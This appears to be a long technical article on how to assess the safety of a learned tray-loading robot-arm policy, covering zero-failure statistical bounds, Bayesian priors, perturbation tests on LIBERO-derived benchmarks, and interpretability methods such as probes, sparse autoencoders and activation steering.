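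Researchers can often run fewer trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a new policy is better than an old one. In each round, both policies attempt the task and receive scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator starts a running total at 1 and multiplies it each round by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using the earlier rounds. The evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better if the total reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the new policy is no better. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

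A sequential test can save time only by rejecting a bad arm early. It cannot accept an arm before the 3 million clean cycles are complete. If a tester accepted arms after 1 million clean cycles, an arm that fails once in a million cycles on average would have a 37% chance of passing, and the tester wanted that chance to be at most 5%. The same reasoning applies to any other stopping point short of 3 million.

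Much of the reduction in trials needed to compare policies comes from graded scores, which credit a policy for completing part of a task. According to Abuelsamen, Snyder's group needed 18 trials with a continuous score to detect a difference that took 80 trials with pass or fail. An assessor could similarly record how close the arm came to the worker's hand in each cycle. This would help if close calls became steadily more common as the danger increased, as they might with worn brakes. But a policy that waits only when it sees blue gloves may stay well away from the worker's hand in every cycle until it meets a bare hand and doesn't wait, so the earlier distances would not reveal the danger.

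Simulation can supply millions of test cycles cheaply, but they support a safety claim only to the extent that simulated failures match real ones. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts at a task in simulation and 47 of 50 on a real arm.

### What the count means for aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before robots used learned policies. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft-style requirements, under which a system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to a mean time between failures of about 10 billion hours. Testing one system until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

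They also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could reduce the testing needed. In one earlier experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as researchers removed six bugs. A curve fitted to this trend implied that the program would meet the requirement once researchers had removed 23 bugs. But each bug takes longer to find than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

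Other specialists agree that testing supports only limited claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that it is difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. NASA concluded that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use the most rigorous design methods available, meaning mathematical specification and proof. NASA's advice assumes a design that engineers can reason about, which a learned policy lacks.

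Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars would take millions of miles, if not billions. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula used for the arm, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

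A claim about a more common event needs less testing. Bishop (2016), writing on a mailing list for safety engineers under the title *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep crashes from killing people. According to RAND's graph, this would take about 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

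Bishop's idea could help the assessor too. Suppose that when the arm enters the slot while a hand is there, it traps the hand one time in 100. To keep trapped hands to one in a million cycles, such entries must then be limited to one in 10,000 cycles, and 30,000 cycles without such an entry would support that claim. One arm can run that many in a month. But the assessor would need separate evidence for the figure of one in 100, such as measurements of the arm's force and of how quickly people pull their hands away.

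### When one trial resembles the next

The bound assumes that trials are independent, but failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao give several reasons. The inputs may move into a region that the software handles badly and stay there for a while, a first error may corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions may grow steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. For the arm, low sunlight might confuse the policy for half an hour every clear winter afternoon, and two hundred trials on one cloudy day would not reveal the problem.

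Salako and Zhao model clustering with two numbers, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures bunch together, and the probability that a failure follows a success falls to (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). With a failure rate of 1.5% and independent trials, the arm would pass all 200 trials about 5% of the time. If λ is 0.9, the same arm would pass them all 73% of the time, and the assessor would need nearly 2,000 clean trials to support the same bound on the failure rate.

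Nobody can estimate λ from a record without failures. Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor suspects clustering, clean trials at first raise confidence in the system but eventually lower it. A good system that fails once in 100,000 runs becomes less and less likely to have a clean record as the record grows. But a system whose failures all come in one unbroken run never fails once it has started well, so after enough clean trials, the assessor has more reason to suspect this second kind of system. So an extremely long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy or that the observers missed failures. Confidence does not fall this way if the system has a real chance of containing no faults, but Salako and Zhao do not expect that of learned driving software.

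Spreading the trials over different days, workers and batches of trays makes them less alike. If 200 trials come from ten sessions, and all the trials in a session might succeed or fail together, a cautious assessor can count them as only ten trials, for which the bound is 26%.

### What a rationale is worth in trials

All these counts assume that the assessor has no reason besides the test results to trust or distrust the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method for including other reasons. Applied to the arm, it expresses the value of a design rationale as a number of test cycles.

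In the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence means that an arm worse than the claim would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that an arm that has passed is 95% likely to meet the claim. Suppose that 100 makers each submit an arm, and that ten of the arms fail once in ten million cycles while the other 90 fail slightly more often than the claimed once in a million. After 3 million cycles, about seven of the ten good arms and four or five of the 90 bad ones will have had no failures, so nearly four in ten of the arms that passed will not meet the claim.

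To calculate how likely a particular arm is to be good, the assessor needs a prior, which is the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. Few people could honestly give all of these probabilities. If they pick a convenient curve instead, they make assumptions they cannot defend, and when the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions largely determine the answer.

Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in ten million". The confidence is θ, and the failure rate is ε, an engineering goal stricter than the claim p that the tests have to support. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the tests.

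For a clean record, that worst case is easy to construct. If the arm meets its goal, assume that it only just does, with a failure rate of exactly ε, because a better arm would be even more likely to produce a clean record. If it misses the goal, assume that its rate is just above p, because that is the kind of bad arm that tests are least likely to catch. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence after n clean cycles:

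confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Setting the odds to 19 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

For a claim of one in a million and a goal of one in ten million, p − ε is 0.0000009. The result depends strongly on θ:

| Confidence in the goal before testing (θ) | Clean cycles needed | Time for one arm |
|---|---|---|
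| 0.9 | 0.83 million | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 3.3 million | 9 years |
| 0.1 | 5.7 million | 15.7 years |

If θ is 0.9, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1, and the clean cycles only have to roughly double them. If θ is 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to increase by a factor of 171. A rationale that justifies raising θ from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore saves about 4.9 million cycles, or more than 13 years of testing on one arm.

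Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's driving example, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death would be enough instead of 275 million, while with 10% confidence the fleet would need 476 million. (Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles at the time.)

With this method, tests without failures can never justify a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower rate. When failures do occur, the method can require far more testing than the classical calculation. After 43 deaths, a claim to be 20% safer than human drivers would need about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation, because under the worst-case prior for that claim, a good car almost never kills anyone and so would be very unlikely to cause 43 deaths. The worst-case prior also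 depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one from a different question leads to unjustified optimism.

The calculation also cannot detect an exaggerated prior. Suppose the maker persuades the assessor to use a prior of 0.9 when the evidence justifies only 0.5. After 0.83 million clean cycles, the assessor will report 95% confidence, but the correct figure is 68%. If the evidence justifies only 0.1, the correct figure is 19%.

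### What could justify such a prior for an opaque policy?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. The assessor would find the share that met the goal over long operation, then lower it somewhat in case the data are misleading. Such a record may exist for conventional equipment, but it would be hard to assemble for learned policies, because showing that a single earlier policy met a goal of one failure in ten million cycles takes about 30 million cycles without a failure. Only a maker with a large fleet could collect that many in a reasonable time, and the earlier policies would still have to resemble the new one in relevant ways.

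Learned policies have not performed well enough in unfamiliar settings to justify high confidence there. Yang and colleagues took policies trained only on data from real robots and tested them on 120 new tasks in simulation. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 28% of the time. This figure does not estimate θ for the arm, because the arm does one familiar job and most failed tasks would not hurt anyone. But Agia argues that any deployed policy will eventually meet situations that make it err, however large and varied its training data. An assessor should therefore not start from the hope that the policy has no faults.

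For self-driving cars, the strongest source of prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues discuss is a separate safety system. A simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. The arm could have a similar device that limits its speed or force. The assessor's 0.9 confidence would then apply to the whole robot, but most of it would come from this device, which engineers can explain.

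Evidence about the policy itself can also raise θ. If the assessor learns that the arm waits for hands of every kind and ignores empty gloves, the policy is more likely to be good, even without a complete rationale. But no formula converts such findings into a value of θ, so someone has to judge whether they justify 0.3 or 0.7. In the example, that choice changes the amount of testing needed by about 1.9 million cycles.

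### When service differs from testing

Every calculation so far depends on Salako and Zhao's condition for statistical testing that each test case must be as likely to occur in testing as in operation. In the Toyota study, success rates fell on most tasks when the team altered features such as lighting, colours, objects and work stations. On 16 simulated tasks included in pretraining, policies with broad pretraining beat single-task policies by a statistically clear margin on 3 tasks under familiar conditions and on 10 under altered ones. *RL-100* reports that its system kept performing well under significant changes without retraining, so the size of the effect varies from policy to policy.

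The arm's overall failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of how common each situation is times how often the arm fails in it. If no situation is more than k times as common in service as in testing, the failure rate in service is at most k times the failure rate in testing.

Suppose the worker reaches in while holding a rag in one of every 10,000 test cycles but one of every 100 factory cycles. Then k is 100. The bound of 1.5% from 200 clean trials becomes 150%, which rules nothing out, since a failure rate can't exceed 100%. After 3 million clean cycles, the bound rises from one failure in a million cycles to one in 10,000, or from one failure in 1,000 days to one in ten days. If a situation never occurs in testing, k has no upper limit, and the tests place no bound on how often the arm fails because of it.

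The assessor can avoid part of this problem by using the probability of failure per demand, as engineers who build protection systems often do. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, which for the arm means a hand reaching into the slot. If the worker reaches in ten times as often in the factory as on the bench, a limit on failures per reach still holds, provided that the reaches are similar. But only trials with a reach now count, so if a hand reached in during only 20 of the 200 trials, the bound is 14% per reach.

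Rare situations are hard to test even when test conditions match service perfectly. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 cycles, 200 trials will miss it 98% of the time, yet the arm will encounter it about every ten days in service. To keep failures in that situation below one in a million cycles overall, the arm must fail in fewer than one in 100 encounters. Showing this takes about 300 encounters without a failure, which would require 3 million cycles of ordinary operation. If someone has thought of the situation, a tester could set it up on purpose and produce that many encounters in a day.

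## Changing the situation to find what the policy relies on

To find out whether the arm waits for hands or for blue gloves, a tester can repeat a trial with a bare hand. In this kind of test, called a perturbation test, the tester changes one feature of a situation, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether the policy's behaviour changes only when it should. Suppose a policy that responds to hands waits for a bare hand 99% of the time, and a policy that responds to blue waits for one 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing the arm wait once for a bare hand multiplies the odds that it responds to hands rather than blue by 99, whereas the 200 trials with gloved hands did not change those odds.

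The bare-hand trial can distinguish only between these two explanations. A policy that responds to the worker's sleeve would also wait for a bare hand, so the tester has to plan a series of changes.

### How to run the test

1. Before any trials, list the features that should affect the policy's behaviour and those that should not. For waiting, the position of a hand should matter, while the colour of a glove and the type of lamp should not.
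2. Choose starting states that the tester can set up twice. In simulation, a random seed can fix the whole scene. On a real robot, evaluators can line objects up with a saved camera image, as the Toyota team did.
3. Run the policy twice from each state, once with nothing changed and once with a single feature changed. Randomise which run comes first, so that a warming motor does not favour one version.
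4. Compare the two outcomes of each pair, then increase the size of the change to find where the behaviour breaks down.

The tester needs to include changes that should not affect the robot's movement, such as a new poster behind the bench, and changes that should, such as removing the object or asking for a different one. Both are needed because a policy that repeats one memorised movement will pass every test in which that movement is still correct.

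### Why matched pairs save trials

Some starting states are harder than others. If the tester used different states for the unchanged and changed trials, a difference in success might only mean that one set was harder. When each state is instead run as a pair, once with the change and once without, the policy usually fails both times from a hard state and succeeds both times from an easy one. As *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) explains, only the pairs whose two runs end differently contribute to the net difference.

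Abuelsamen calculates how many pairs a tester needs when comparing two policies, and the same arithmetic applies to one policy in two versions of a scene. Let d be the share of pairs that disagree and δ the difference in success rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs is

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If the difference is 20 percentage points and 30% of pairs disagree, n is 57. In a typical result, about 14 of the 57 states would fail only after the change and about 3 would fail only before it. If the change made no difference, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

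Those 57 pairs take 114 rollouts, while two separate groups would take 186. The saving depends on d, which Abuelsamen had to assume because robotics papers do not report it. If half the pairs disagree, the tester needs 96 pairs and saves nothing. A policy that builds its movements from random noise may succeed once and fail once from the same state, which raises d, so it helps to run some unchanged states twice to measure how often the outcome changes. However, treating repeated runs of one scene as independent scenes makes a result look more certain than it is.

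Smaller effects take far more trials to detect. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 rollouts for each combination of policy and object. Six pairs of trials can be enough to detect a large effect. If a policy waits for the gloved hand and ignores the bare one in all six pairs, the chance of a result that lopsided, in either direction, would be about 3% if there were no real difference.

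### What happened when researchers disturbed LIBERO

LIBERO's standard test covers 40 simulated tabletop tasks, and most current policies pass nearly all of it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that six policies scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on it, too close together to tell much about which is better. Three benchmarks alter these tasks to test what the policies rely on.

In October 2025, *LIBERO-PRO* tested OpenVLA, π₀ and its successor π₀.₅ with changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, using 50 rollouts per task. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the ordinary test fell to 0% under some changes. OpenVLA and π₀ failed every time once an object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π₀.₅ did so beyond about 0.4.

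The most revealing trials were those where the robot should have changed its behaviour. It was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still went for the salad dressing along almost the same path. These observations were qualitative, but they fit the sharp drop in scores.

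Rewording the instruction or changing how the objects looked reduced performance much less. *LIBERO-PRO* attributes most of this apparent robustness to memorisation, since the memorised movement still works after such changes. An average over all the changes can therefore be misleading. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, note that OpenVLA's overall LIBERO-PRO score is 52%, although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

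Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, published the same month, tested ten models under seven kinds of change: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background and noise in the images. Success fell from about 95% to below 30% under modest changes of viewpoint or starting pose. Three of the ten show how uneven the damage was:

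| Policy | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

Rewording hurt OpenVLA-OFT so little that it seemed to understand language well. Fei and colleagues checked this by giving it a blank instruction. On the suite of tasks about picking out objects, its success hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success dropped almost to zero because the policy tended to carry on with the original task. It had coped with the new wording by ignoring the words. (Why a network ignores an instruction that it receives is a question about its internals.)

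A similar check explained why new lighting did little harm to some policies. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so the policies did rely on vision. Three of them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts when only the room camera was blacked out, using the camera on the robot's wrist, whose close view changes less with the lighting. An engineer who knows this could check what happens when grease covers the wrist camera.

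In the benchmark *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (November 2026) also disturbed the joint readings and the commands sent to the motors. They applied 22 disturbances at three strengths, across 40 tasks and five random seeds, for 13,200 disturbed rollouts per policy. They paired each of these with one of 200 undisturbed rollouts, matched by task and seed. The total for seven policies was 93,800 rollouts.

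Two of the seven policies, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each succeeded in 95.00% of undisturbed rollouts. The tie is approximate, because 190 successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 91% to 97%. Under disturbance, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.38% of rollouts and AVA-VLA in 49.67%. They also failed in different ways, which the undisturbed scores did not show. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut AVA-VLA to 1.6% of its undisturbed success rate, while GR00T-N1.7 kept at least 60% of its own.

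An average over disturbances depends on how many of each kind it includes. Ten of the 22 disturbances affect vision and only two affect the physical scene, so for a factory with steady lighting and a slow computer, the separate results are more useful than the average. Delaying commands by five steps reduced all seven policies to between 16% and 45% of their undisturbed success.

### How the best policies score now

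The 2025 figures no longer describe the best systems. *JevVLA* (2026) reports a score of 80.2% over all 10,030 disturbed tasks in LIBERO-Plus. Changes to the arm's starting pose are still the hardest, at 65.6%. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.1% for the best policy it tested on a subset of 1,506 tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results for π₀.₅, which was not among the ten models in the original study. It loses only 11.2 points from its ordinary score of 96.9%.

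Policies still do worse on LIBERO-PRO when a change requires the robot to move differently. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a policy trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks that succeeded 93% of the time with reworded instructions, but only 18% with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks. RageVLA, which was trained on rearranged scenes, scores 72% across all the changes and 55% across just moved objects and changed tasks. A larger version scores one percentage point higher on both measures.

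Tang and colleagues trained a general reasoning model by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. It succeeds 74.4% of the time on the ordinary tasks, less often than π₀.₅. But it succeeds 57.4% of the time on a new task in a familiar scene, compared with 0.75% for π₀.₅, and 57.5% of the time when objects swap places, compared with 20.8%. It takes about 4.3 seconds to reason about each move even on a fast processor, which is much too slow to react to a hand.

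The 0.75% needs a caveat because, according to Singh and Kanjilal, scores on changed tasks depend on which instruction the evaluators gave the policy. π₀.₅ averages 1% on the benchmark's leaderboard but 26% in an independent re-evaluation that took its instructions from a different source. A tester who changes an instruction should therefore check what text the policy received.

The highest scores come from another type of system, which improves a program, or the software around a general model, for each task. *VISTA* (2026) reports averages of 7% to 49% on four LIBERO-PRO suites before such tuning and 89% to 100% after it. *RoboAuto* (2026) reports an average of 87.4% over 83 settings, 70 from LIBERO-PRO. These results show that the disturbed tasks are solvable, but not how well these systems would handle a change they had not been tuned for.

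### Testing the tray-loading arm

For the arm, the assessor might begin with five changes, each from matched starting states:

| Change | What the arm should do | If it does | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare hand replaces the gloved hand | Wait | It does not need the glove | It relies on the glove and must not work beside bare hands |
| An empty blue glove lies near the slot | Keep loading | Blue alone does not stop it | Blue alone can stop it, so the glove may be its cue |
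| The hand arrives at an unusual moment | Wait | It does not need the usual timing | Its pause may be part of a routine |
| The tray sits 5 cm further left | Place parts 5 cm further left | It locates the tray | It may have memorised the tray's position |
| Factory lamps replace the bench lamps | Behave as before | These lamps make little difference | Brightness, glare and colour each need a separate test |

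The first two rows should be read together. An arm that waits for both bare hands and empty gloves responds to hands, to blue, and perhaps to any unfamiliar object near the slot. Waiting for an empty glove wastes a few seconds, but ignoring a bare hand could crush it. The assessor should therefore record whether the arm waited as well as whether it loaded the tray, because an arm that stops safely in a strange situation would count as a failure on LIBERO.

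These trials should use a dummy hand. To check that the policy responds the same way to a gloved dummy and a gloved real hand, the tester can switch off the arm's motors and record the movements the policy commands for each. This shows only the policy's first response, not a whole rollout, because the arm doesn't move and so the images don't change.

Six pairs may be enough to reject the arm, but showing that it is safe takes far more trials. Even if the arm waits in all 57 bare-hand trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5% per reach. At that rate, a worker who reaches in bare-handed ten times a day could experience a failure every two days on average. The assessor can use the perturbation test to choose which situations to run the additional trials in.

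### What the results leave open

A perturbation test can reveal dependence only on the features that testers change. If nobody varies the worker's sleeve, the test won't show whether the policy relies on it. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a dependence when the policy can rely on another feature instead. Suppose the arm waits if it detects either a blue glove or a white sleeve. It passes a test with a bare hand in a white sleeve and another with a gloved hand in a dark sleeve, but it won't wait for a bare hand in a dark sleeve.

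Testing changes in combination takes many more rollouts. Seven features make 21 possible pairs of changes, and running 57 matched trials of two rollouts each for every pair would take 2,394 rollouts. Yet several things often change at once when a robot moves from a bench to a factory. Abuelsamen cites the Colosseum benchmark, in which single changes cut success by a third to a half and all the changes together cut it by more than three quarters. Automated search can look for bad combinations, but only among the features someone has given it to vary.

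A maker can also train on the disturbances. This can fix the problem, because when objects appear in random places during training, a memorised place no longer predicts the right movement. RageVLA trained on more than 130,000 generated demonstrations in which objects and furniture had moved and turned. But its designers did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and its weakest result came from a test that changed the objects' appearance. Once training includes a disturbance, a test with the same disturbance resembles the training data, and a pass again has several possible explanations. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) goes further, allowing an agent up to five practice episodes on layouts drawn from LIBERO-PRO's own position changes before scoring it on unseen layouts. An assessor should therefore keep some kinds of change secret from the maker.

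Singh and Kanjilal acknowledge that a high LIBERO-PRO score does not show how a policy succeeds, since the policy could be replaying movements that happen to suit the test layouts. They therefore tested the inputs to their own policy, RageVLA, which receives a separate list of the objects' positions along with its camera data. When they shuffled the positions in that list and left the images correct, success on one suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they moved the target object by 28 cm, the policy still succeeded 86.5% of the time. These results are good evidence that it acts on the positions it receives, and they supply part of a rationale. The shuffling test was possible because RageVLA has an input with a clear meaning, unlike a network that goes straight from images to movements.

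Most of these results come from simulation, where a tester can move a lamp thousands of times with little effort. But a simulated lamp may not reproduce the glare of a real one on a metal tray, and a policy can do far better or worse in simulation than in reality. Abuelsamen describes a method that runs matched trials in both settings and corrects the simulated results. It reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but saves none when they are unrelated. For the tray-loading arm, the five changes in the table are easy enough to make on the real bench.

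Failures also need careful interpretation. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation. The evidence is strong for the policies it tested, but it does not show that every successful policy lacks the skill. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout, so those policies had little need to learn where objects were. Even so, π₀.₅ succeeded 38% of the time on one suite after the objects were moved, while the other two policies scored zero.

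Some disturbances also remove information that any robot would need. One test in *LIBERO-MOR*, at its strongest setting, deletes most of the descriptive words from an instruction but still requires the original object. If the instruction is reduced to "the bowl" and the policy picks up the wrong one, the failure does not show that the policy relies on a spurious cue. Before calling such a result a defect, the tester should ask whether a careful person with the same images and words could have done the task.

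## Looking inside the policy and checking its stated reasons

A perturbation test can show that a robot reached for the soup when told to get tomato sauce, but not why. An assessor who knew why could predict failures in untested scenes. Researchers look for the reason in the network's activations and in the explanations that some models write alongside their actions. Either can mislead an assessor, because an activation or a written explanation may accompany an action without causing it.

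### Probes

Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the tray-loading network registers hands at all. They feed recorded images through the policy, save the activations of one layer, and label each image according to whether a hand is near the slot. They then fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations:

P(hand) = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses probes on the activations of π₀.₅ to monitor the policy as it runs.

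If the probe predicts well on new images, the activations contain information about hands or about something that accompanies hands. Every hand on the training bench wore a blue glove, so a probe fitted to those recordings might be detecting blue. The assessor would need to test the probe on images of bare hands and empty gloves to find out.

Even a probe that detects real hands would not show that the arm waits because of them. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, researchers kept each scene the same but asked for a different object that the robot could also see and reach. Four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π₀.₅ completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the requested object in 5.8%. Yet linear probes recovered the requested object from the policies' activations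 with high accuracy, even though that information rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

The policies did make some use of language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π₀.₅'s success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO's Goal tasks. These tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart. On the Object tasks, where the scene usually reveals the target, success fell only to 64.9%.

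*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap. In every language-driven policy studied, a probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But when π₀.₅ was told not to do a task, it still completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. A factory manager who added "do not move while a hand is in the slot" to the arm's instruction could not assume it would have any effect, even if a probe found the sentence in the activations.

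### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder splits activations into separate features without labels. This is useful because a single activation rarely means anything by itself. A network represents more things than a layer has activations, so it spreads each thing over many of them.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain how the method works. An encoder turns the list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths α₁, α₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up fixed directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

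x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. If training goes well, one feature might be active only when the gripper is about to close, and another only when it is holding a bowl.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. In earlier work, a person looked at the inputs that activated a feature most strongly and wrote down what they had in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead chose names from a fixed list and tested each name on recordings they had not used to choose it. They kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the times the feature was active.

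Researchers disagree about how general these features are. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, which classed at most one feature in ten as general and most of the rest as memorised because they were active in only a few scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result to the study's method, which averaged the activations at each moment before looking for features. When they kept the activations separate, they found many features in OpenVLA whose names were still correct on an unseen task.

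To measure how much damage averaging can do, Grant and colleagues replaced π₀.₅'s activations with versions that an autoencoder had rebuilt from averages. The rebuilt activations captured more than 95% of the variation in the averaged data, but the policy's success rate dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. A description of a network can therefore score almost perfectly on a statistical measure and still leave out what the robot needs to work. The same averaging made almost no difference to SmolVLA, a smaller policy, so an assessor can't assume that a method checked on one design will work on another.

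### Changing the activations while the robot runs

Probes and autoencoders show which activations in a network accompany an action in recordings. To test whether those activations cause the action, researchers change them and see whether the action changes. Pushing the activations in a chosen direction as the robot moves is called steering.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) presented the first framework for steering VLAs in this way. They found groups of neurons in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and held each group at a fixed value. In ten simulated tasks, the arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons held on than with the "slow" ones. The network had never learned from robot data what those words meant for an arm, so some of their meaning seems to have carried over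 from its earlier training on language.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test on their named features. For 12 of 14 directions of motion in OpenVLA, holding one feature at a high value raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions had little effect. In π₀.₅, the features also controlled the arm but had the opposite effect. Turning up the feature that accompanied movement along one axis cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. An engineer who relied on the recordings alone would have identified a feature that mattered but misjudged its effect.

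Steering can also make a policy more successful. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish π₀.₅'s successful rollouts from its failures, then pushed the policy's activations along the directions the probes found. On 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering in a random direction left it at 44.0%. On two real-robot tasks with 50 trials each, average success rose from 18% to 38%.

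The method does not explain the failures it corrects. Lei and colleagues had to find out by trial whether to add or subtract each direction, and they warn that a direction which predicts failure need not cause it. The corrections did not always transfer. In a task where the robot had to put alphabet soup in a basket, a direction that helped when objects had swapped places reduced success from about 59% without steering to 46% when the surroundings had changed. The robot had mostly confused the soup with butter in the first case and with salad dressing in the second.

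### Replaying one task inside another

Steering along one direction cannot show whether a robot is heading for an object or for the place where the object used to be. Each object had its usual place in the training data, so any feature the network learned may combine the object with its location. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that reliably put soup into a basket until they moved the basket five centimetres, after which it dropped the soup on the floor.

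They investigated with activation injection, which replaces a whole set of activations at once. In π₀.₅, one part of the network processes the images and instruction, and a smaller part, the action expert, generates the movements. The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the policy on task A and record the action expert's activations throughout a successful rollout.
2. Start task B, with a different scene in front of the cameras.
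3. At every moment, overwrite the activations in two late layers of the action expert with those recorded at the same moment of task A.
4. Compare the robot's movements with those it makes in each task when nobody interferes.

If the injected activations represented a goal such as "pick up the soup", the rest of the network might still look for a suitable object in the new scene. If they represented a path through space, the robot would repeat task A's movements whatever the cameras showed. π₀.₅ followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Other policies gave weaker or less clear results:

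| Policy | Injected episodes | Followed task A | Succeeded at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The third column depends on how the researchers scored resemblance. They left out steps that resembled both tasks about equally, which removed 0.3% of steps for π₀.₅ but 60% for X-VLA. When they compared the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions, GR00T N1.5's score fell from 57.0% to 6.7%.

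The injected activations were unusual. In one of the two layers, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. Any large disturbance might push a network into some familiar routine, so Grant and colleagues also injected random activations of the same magnitude. These disrupted π₀.₅, but its movements resembled task A no more often than chance, so the earlier effect came from the content of the recorded activations.

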